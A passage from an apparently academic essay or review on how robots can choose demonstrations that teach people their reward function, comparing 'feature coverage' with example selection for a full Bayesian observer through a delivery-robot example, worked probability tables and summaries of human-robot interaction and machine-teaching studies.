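In both 2026 studies, people taught the robot and knew every objective in advance, so nobody had to discover that a feature existed or infer its weight from the robot's behaviour. The improvements in reward measure what the robot learned, so they are only indirect evidence about people who are learning a robot's objective. The participants' wrong guesses after watching the arm move are more relevant.

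Other researchers have studied people as the learners. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* compares a broad range of techniques for explaining an agent's reward to people. *Improving the Transparency of Robot Policies Using Demonstrations and Reward Communication* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2025) combines examples with explicit information about the reward.

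*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes a technique that splits the reward into a part for each feature and shows how an action contributes to each part. For the delivery robot's route around the mud and through the noise, the display would show 0 for mud, −1 for noise and −2 for the extra steps. It would both name the overlooked feature and show how much it changes the reward.

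*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* tested two types of explanation on 124 people who were learning how a program played a simple strategy game. Bars showed the types of reward the program expected, and highlighted maps showed which parts of the screen it was focusing on. Only the group that saw both understood the program significantly better than the control group. Reward bars come close to naming features, so this is some evidence that naming alone is not enough. But with four groups of roughly 30 people, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from the bars alone.

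## When does feature coverage beat choosing examples for a full Bayesian observer?

A delivery robot without a voice can't tell a bystander to pay attention to noise. It has to choose which examples to show without knowing which features he will notice. It could choose them as if he were a full Bayesian observer, or it could show a separate example for each feature.

### Counting covered features

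Feature coverage needs a list of features, with a range of plausible weights and a threshold δᵢ for each. The threshold is the largest difference in feature i that the observer overlooks. The list leaves out one feature, such as the number of steps, which serves as the reference for the others.

A listed feature matters in an example if some other weight from its range, with the remaining weights unchanged, would change the robot's total of that feature by more than δᵢ. It matters visibly if no other listed feature matters in the same example. Then

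coverage = number of listed features that visibly matter in at least one example

Suppose again that the delivery robot's true penalties are 3 for mud and 1 for noise, that both penalties can range from 0 to 5, and that going round either hazard takes two extra steps. On a route with a single patch of mud, the robot goes round, but it would drive through if the mud penalty were 1, so mud visibly matters. On a route with a single noisy area, the robot drives through, but it would go round if the noise penalty were 3, so noise visibly matters too. Together, these isolating examples bring the coverage to 2.

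The combined example, in which the direct route runs through both hazards, scores 0 because both features matter in it, so neither matters alone. If we dropped the condition that a feature must matter alone, it would score 2 by itself, and the count would not reflect whether a person could take in both features at once.

A method built for a full Bayesian observer instead chooses examples to maximise P(true weights | examples). This probability depends on the observer's prior beliefs and on all the weights each example rules out, whereas coverage does not depend on her beliefs. No published robot study seems to have used a coverage count of this kind.

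### Choosing examples and learning from them

Both the robot's rule for picking examples and the person's way of learning from them can vary. Zhu and colleagues compare teaching to sending a coded message. The teacher encodes what it wants to convey as a set of examples, and the learner decodes them using its own method of learning. When a robot picks examples for a full Bayesian observer, the person watching may decode them differently from that observer.

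One observer described earlier knows that both hazards may matter but notices only one of them, at random, each time she sees the combined example. We assume that she always notices a hazard that appears alone. The table compares her average belief in the true pair of penalties, which starts at 1/4, with that of a full Bayesian observer.

| Examples shown | Full Bayesian observer | Observer who notices one hazard at a time |
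|---|---|---|
| Combined, once | 1 | 1/2 |
| Mud alone | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Combined, twice | 1 | 3/4 |
| Mud alone, then noise alone | 1 | 1 |

A robot that assumes a full Bayesian observer stops after showing the combined example, because that observer's belief in the truth can't rise any further. An observer who notices one hazard at a time then has only half of what she needs. Two examples that each isolate one hazard teach both observers everything, and the only drawback for the full Bayesian observer is the time it takes to watch one more example.

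With room for only one example, the combined one is never worse. If she has a chance p of noticing both hazards in it, her average belief afterwards is (1 + p)/2, compared with 1/2 after an isolating example. With room for two, showing one isolating example for each hazard is better unless she is certain to notice both hazards in the combined one. The isolating examples bring her belief to 1, while seeing the combined example twice brings it to 1 − (1 − p)²/4 on average.

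A robot that maximises belief also chooses isolating examples if it has the right observer model. If it knew that the observer noticed one hazard at a time, and it had two examples to show, it would pick the two isolating ones because they lead to a belief of 1 rather than 3/4. Feature coverage can therefore substitute for an accurate observer model when the robot knows that people miss features but not which ones.

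Merker and colleagues provide a parallel from the reverse setting, where the person teaches the robot. Their robot starts with no assumption about how the features the person neglected affect the reward. When it follows the usual rule of asking the most informative question, it therefore compares trajectories that differ in exactly those features, without separate instruction. In the most favourable case, with two neglected features and four questions, it learned a reward 30.8 per cent better than a robot that took the person's demonstrations at face value.

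### Five features

Now suppose that there are five hazards, each with its own detour, and that the observer notices one at random on each showing of an example that contains all five. When k hazards remain unnoticed, she needs 5/k more showings on average to notice a new one. The average number of showings before she has noticed all of them is

5/5 + 5/4 + 5/3 + 5/2 + 5/1 ≈ 11.4

Five isolating examples would achieve the same result, but five showings of the combined example have about a 4 per cent chance of being enough.

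The advantage shrinks quickly if she notices more than one feature at a time. If she notices two of the five at random each time, she needs about 5.3 showings on average to notice all five, and if she notices three, she needs about 3.2. The table shows how many of the five she has noticed on average after a given number of examples.

| Examples shown | Isolating | Combined, notices one | Combined, notices two | Combined, notices three |
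|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.9 |

Someone who notices two hazards at a time learns more from the combined example until there is room for five examples. After that, isolating examples teach them more, but by less than half a feature. The case for coverage is therefore strong only if people notice very few of the features at once, and a robot with room for three examples should be fairly sure of this before it drops the combined one.

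These figures rest on several simplifying assumptions, which don't all favour the same side. One is that attention is random, which it probably isn't in real people. An observer who stays on one feature for many viewings, as the rats did in the lever experiment, would need far more than 11.4 showings. An observer who deliberately looked at a new feature each time would need five, the same number as with isolating examples.

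The observer also remembers everything she has noticed and never misses a hazard that appears alone. If she sometimes missed one, she would need more than five isolating examples. She might also miss everything in a cluttered scene, and then an isolating example could be better even when there is room for only one. The worked example assumes that one look at a hazard is enough to tell her its penalty, but whether it is depends on how far apart the possible penalties are.

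### A forced choice between mud and noise

Suppose the observer knows that each penalty is either 3 or 4, the true penalties are 4 for mud and 3 for noise, and every clean detour still takes two extra steps. The robot goes around both hazards whichever candidate is true. One isolating example of each hazard raises coverage to its maximum of 2, because the robot would have driven through if the penalty were 1, but neither example rules out any candidate.

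The robot can show which hazard is worse only in an environment where it has to cross one of them. The table gives its choice under each pair of penalties in the two isolating environments and in two that force it to cross one hazard or the other.

| Penalties (mud, noise) | Mud alone | Noise alone | Mud or noise, routes equally long | Three patches of mud, or three noisy areas and two extra steps |
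|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | Round | Round | Either | Mud |
| 3, 4 | Round | Round | Mud | Mud |
| 4, 3 (true) | Round | Round | Noise | Noise |
| 4, 4 | Round | Round | Either | Mud |
| Belief in the truth after this example alone | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |

When the two routes are equally long, the example shows that noise is not worse than mud, which eliminates one pair. In the last environment, the robot takes two extra steps to cross noise instead of mud. Only the true pair predicts that, so a full Bayesian observer could identify it from this example alone. But both features matter in each forced choice, so both examples have a coverage score of 0. A robot that maximised coverage alone would skip the example that identifies the true pair and show the two from which this observer learns nothing.

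Sometimes an isolating example can also separate close penalties. With three patches of mud in a row and a clean detour of ten steps, the robot drives through if the penalty is 3, for a total of 9, and goes round if it is 4. This environment is no better than the two-step detour in terms of coverage, because mud visibly matters in both.

A person also has to notice more to learn from a forced choice. In the last environment, an observer who notices only the mud sees the robot take two extra steps to avoid three patches. She would expect this whether the penalty was 3 or 4, so she learns nothing. An observer who notices only the noise sees the robot drive through three noisy areas when a shorter route that looks clean to her was open. Neither of her candidate noise penalties predicts this, so under the exact rule she eliminates both.

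The simulations in *Asking Smarter Questions* suggest another risk of teaching one feature at a time. As the robot's estimate for the neglected feature grew, its weights on the other features shrank, because Merker and colleagues limit the overall size of the weights. A person who sees a string of examples about noise might similarly conclude that the robot's reward depends on little else.

### Covering trade-offs instead of features

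*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures constraint coverage, which is finer than feature coverage. It starts from every constraint on the reward weights that any available environment could provide, then calculates the share of these constraints that the chosen examples supply.

In the delivery task, the three simplest constraints come from these differences in feature totals between the robot's route and its alternative:

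| Example | Mud | Noise | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round the mud | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Round the noise | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Through the noise instead of the mud | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows complete feature coverage, but constraint coverage also requires the third. The third row equals the first minus the second, but its constraint doesn't follow from theirs, because each constraint is an inequality (one thing is at least as good as another), and inequalities can be added but not subtracted. For example, knowing that mud and noise are each at least as bad as two steps doesn't tell us which of them is worse.

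Larian and colleagues also prove that one environment may not be enough to identify the reward, no matter how much feedback is given there. If a second environment contains a trade-off that no combination of the first's feature differences can reproduce, some wrong reward will fit all the feedback from the first and fail in the second. For example, feedback on a floor without noisy areas can't teach the robot how much noise matters.

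Their algorithm greedily selects environments that add the most new constraints, then greedily selects feedback within them. They tested it on two kinds of grid, with 50 layouts of each, and held out ten layouts to test what the learner had inferred. The algorithm supplied every constraint. On the held-out layouts, the learners behaved optimally on one kind of grid and nearly optimally on the other. They did worse when the same amount of feedback came from randomly chosen environments.

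The learners were programs that knew every feature and used every constraint they received. Constraint coverage is therefore close to choosing examples for a full Bayesian observer, and the experiment gives little evidence about people who miss features. In one grid, Larian and colleagues found that when a teacher could give only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed down the weights more than other types of feedback, because each demonstration implies many constraints at once. Having to take in so many constraints is a reason to expect that a person who follows one feature at a time would find demonstrations hard to use.

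Another of their results suggests that comparisons could help show close trade-offs. A demonstration shows which option is best, but not how two worse options compare. With unlimited feedback, a learner who is told which of any two trajectories is better can narrow down the weights further than one who sees only the best trajectories. If there is always a clean detour, the delivery robot never has to choose between mud and noise. It could still show a person one route through each and indicate which it would rather take. She would have to notice both hazards, but the robot would no longer need an environment that forces the choice.

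### When the robot is wrong about the person

A robot that chooses examples for a full Bayesian observer has a wrong model of its learner if the person attends to only a few reward features. In *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020) studied how much such errors harm teaching. Their learner sorts objects into two groups and keeps a score for each possible sorting rule. When an example contradicts a rule, the learner multiplies that rule's score by 1 − η, where η is the learning rate. At η = 1, the learner drops a rule after one contradiction, as under the exact update rule.

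A mistake about the learner's starting beliefs does provably limited harm. If the teacher's estimate of each initial probability is at most 50 per cent too high or too low, the learner's final error is at most three times the target. The harm from a mistake about the learning rate has no such limit, and in some problems such a mistake leaves the learner wrong at least half of the time.

In simulations with 160 images of moths and butterflies, teachers who overestimated the learning rate left learners with high error, and those who underestimated it showed far too many examples. The teachers seemed to fail mainly because they misjudged when to stop.

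The observer who notices one hazard at a time fits this pattern. Each showing of the combined example has a 1/2 chance of ruling out a candidate that is wrong only about noise, so on average the candidate's probability falls as it would with η = 1/2. Repeating the example therefore helps her, but a robot that assumes η = 1 stops after one showing because it predicts no benefit from more.

Devidze and her colleagues also found that teaching still works when the teacher's knowledge of the features is slightly inaccurate, provided that small changes in the features rarely change how a rule sorts an object. That result doesn't help much here, because they shifted each image's features only a little, whereas a passenger who ignores braking is missing a whole feature. Haug and colleagues conclude that for such a learner, demonstrations alone can't guarantee good performance unless the teaching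 risk is small.

Devidze and colleagues suggest handling a wrong learning rate by measuring the learner's progress and stopping when it is good enough. Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, go further and choose each demonstration after observing how the learner currently behaves. They tested one teacher that knew exactly how the learner updated and another that had only a noisy estimate of the learner's behaviour. In a driving simulator, where the learners were again programs, both taught much faster than random demonstrations, and the less informed teacher did nearly as well. The guarantee for the fully informed teacher applies only if some setting of the learner's own reward produces behaviour close to the teacher's, which may not be possible if the learner misses an important feature.

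With the delivery robot, testing could combine the advantages of both fixed methods. The robot shows the combined example, then asks the observer to predict how it will act around mud and around noise. A full Bayesian observer gets both right and needs only that one example. If the other observer gets the noise wrong, the robot shows her a second example with noise alone. But an observer who missed the noise has an even chance of guessing correctly, so the robot has to ask about it more than once. The closest evidence from people is Lee and colleagues' study, in which tests between lessons reduced the reward lost in people's predictions.

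### Combining belief and coverage

Huang and colleagues combined an observer's belief with a count of the car's strategies. The same formula works with features:

P(true weights | examples) + ν × coverage

The result depends on when coverage starts to count. In their version, ν stays at 0 until the belief stops rising. With a full Bayesian observer as the model, the delivery robot with penalties of 3 and 1 then shows the combined example first, followed by mud alone and noise alone. After all three examples, both kinds of observer know the full reward. After only two, the observer who notices one hazard at a time has an average belief of 3/4, whereas the two isolating examples would have given her 1. If ν is larger than 1/2 from the start, the robot picks the isolating examples first.

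When both penalties are 3 or 4, the formula with a large ν picks the two isolating examples and then the forced choice. This order seems sensible for people, because they see each hazard on its own before they have to compare the two. However, a full Bayesian observer needs only the third example.

Since ν has no natural value, an alternative is to average over observer models. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to the person being a full Bayesian observer and to her noticing one hazard at a time, and chooses examples to maximise her belief in the penalties of 3 and 1, averaged over the two models. If it shows one example, the combined example gives an average belief of 0.75 and an isolating example gives 0.5. If it shows two, any pair that includes the combined example gives at most 0.875, and the two isolating examples give 1. The robot would therefore choose correctly in both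 cases without a separate term for coverage.

A greedy algorithm would still get the second case wrong. It would pick the combined example first, because that is the best single example, and could then reach only 0.875. A robot that chooses the best set instead has to know how many examples it can show and compare whole sets. That comparison is easy with three environments but hard with the 21,216 in the driving simulator.

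### Do the conditions hold for people?

Feature coverage should beat choosing examples for a full Bayesian observer if people notice only a few features at a time and an example that isolates one feature makes them notice it. There must also be room for about one example per feature, and the choices people need to predict must rarely depend on close trade-offs between features.

The evidence that people notice few features is mixed. In the category-learning experiments, people looked less at features that didn't help them, but often looked at three or four when those were useful. If people can do the same with a robot, the combined example loses little with three features and may be better with five. That would fit Lee and colleagues' tasks, where adding features gradually had no overall benefit. Huang and colleagues cite work by Kaustubh Patil and colleagues, in which teaching improved when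 the teacher allowed for a limit on how many examples people recall. That result concerns memory and may not carry over to attention.

It is less certain that examples isolating one feature redirect people's attention to it. Some participants in Lee and colleagues' study overlooked a patch of mud even though it was the only new thing in the scene. Feature coverage doesn't help someone who would miss the noisy area even on an empty floor, and that person needs the robot to name it.

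Some features may be impossible to isolate, such as acceleration and deviation from the initial speed in the driving simulator. If both have a wide range of plausible weights, then when one matters in an example, the other nearly always will too, and neither will count as covered. The car could treat them as one feature, such as smoothness of speed, which is probably closer to how passengers think. But passengers would then not learn how the car weighs one against the other.

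The list of features to cover also has to include those that people might wrongly think affect the robot's reward. A few of Lage and colleagues' participants believed the program was heading for the centre of the screen, and examples that cover only the real features could all be consistent with that belief. An example in which the best path leads away from the centre would correct it, but someone working only from the robot's own reward features would have no reason to include one.

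The number of examples rarely limited these studies, since both the driving study and Lee and colleagues' experiments allowed more examples than there were features. But in the driving study, people who saw only the single example chosen for an exact observer had no later chance to notice what they had missed.

The driving study's test left out close trade-offs, so a similar test would suit feature coverage. Lee and colleagues included them in their hard tests. People did better on those tests after seeing more demanding examples, but in one experiment the same examples led to worse results on the easy tests. The delivery robot case would lead us to expect roughly this pattern, since simple examples suit broad predictions and demanding ones suit fine distinctions. But the differences on the hard tests were only just significant, and the researchers did not choose any of these examples for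 feature coverage as defined here.
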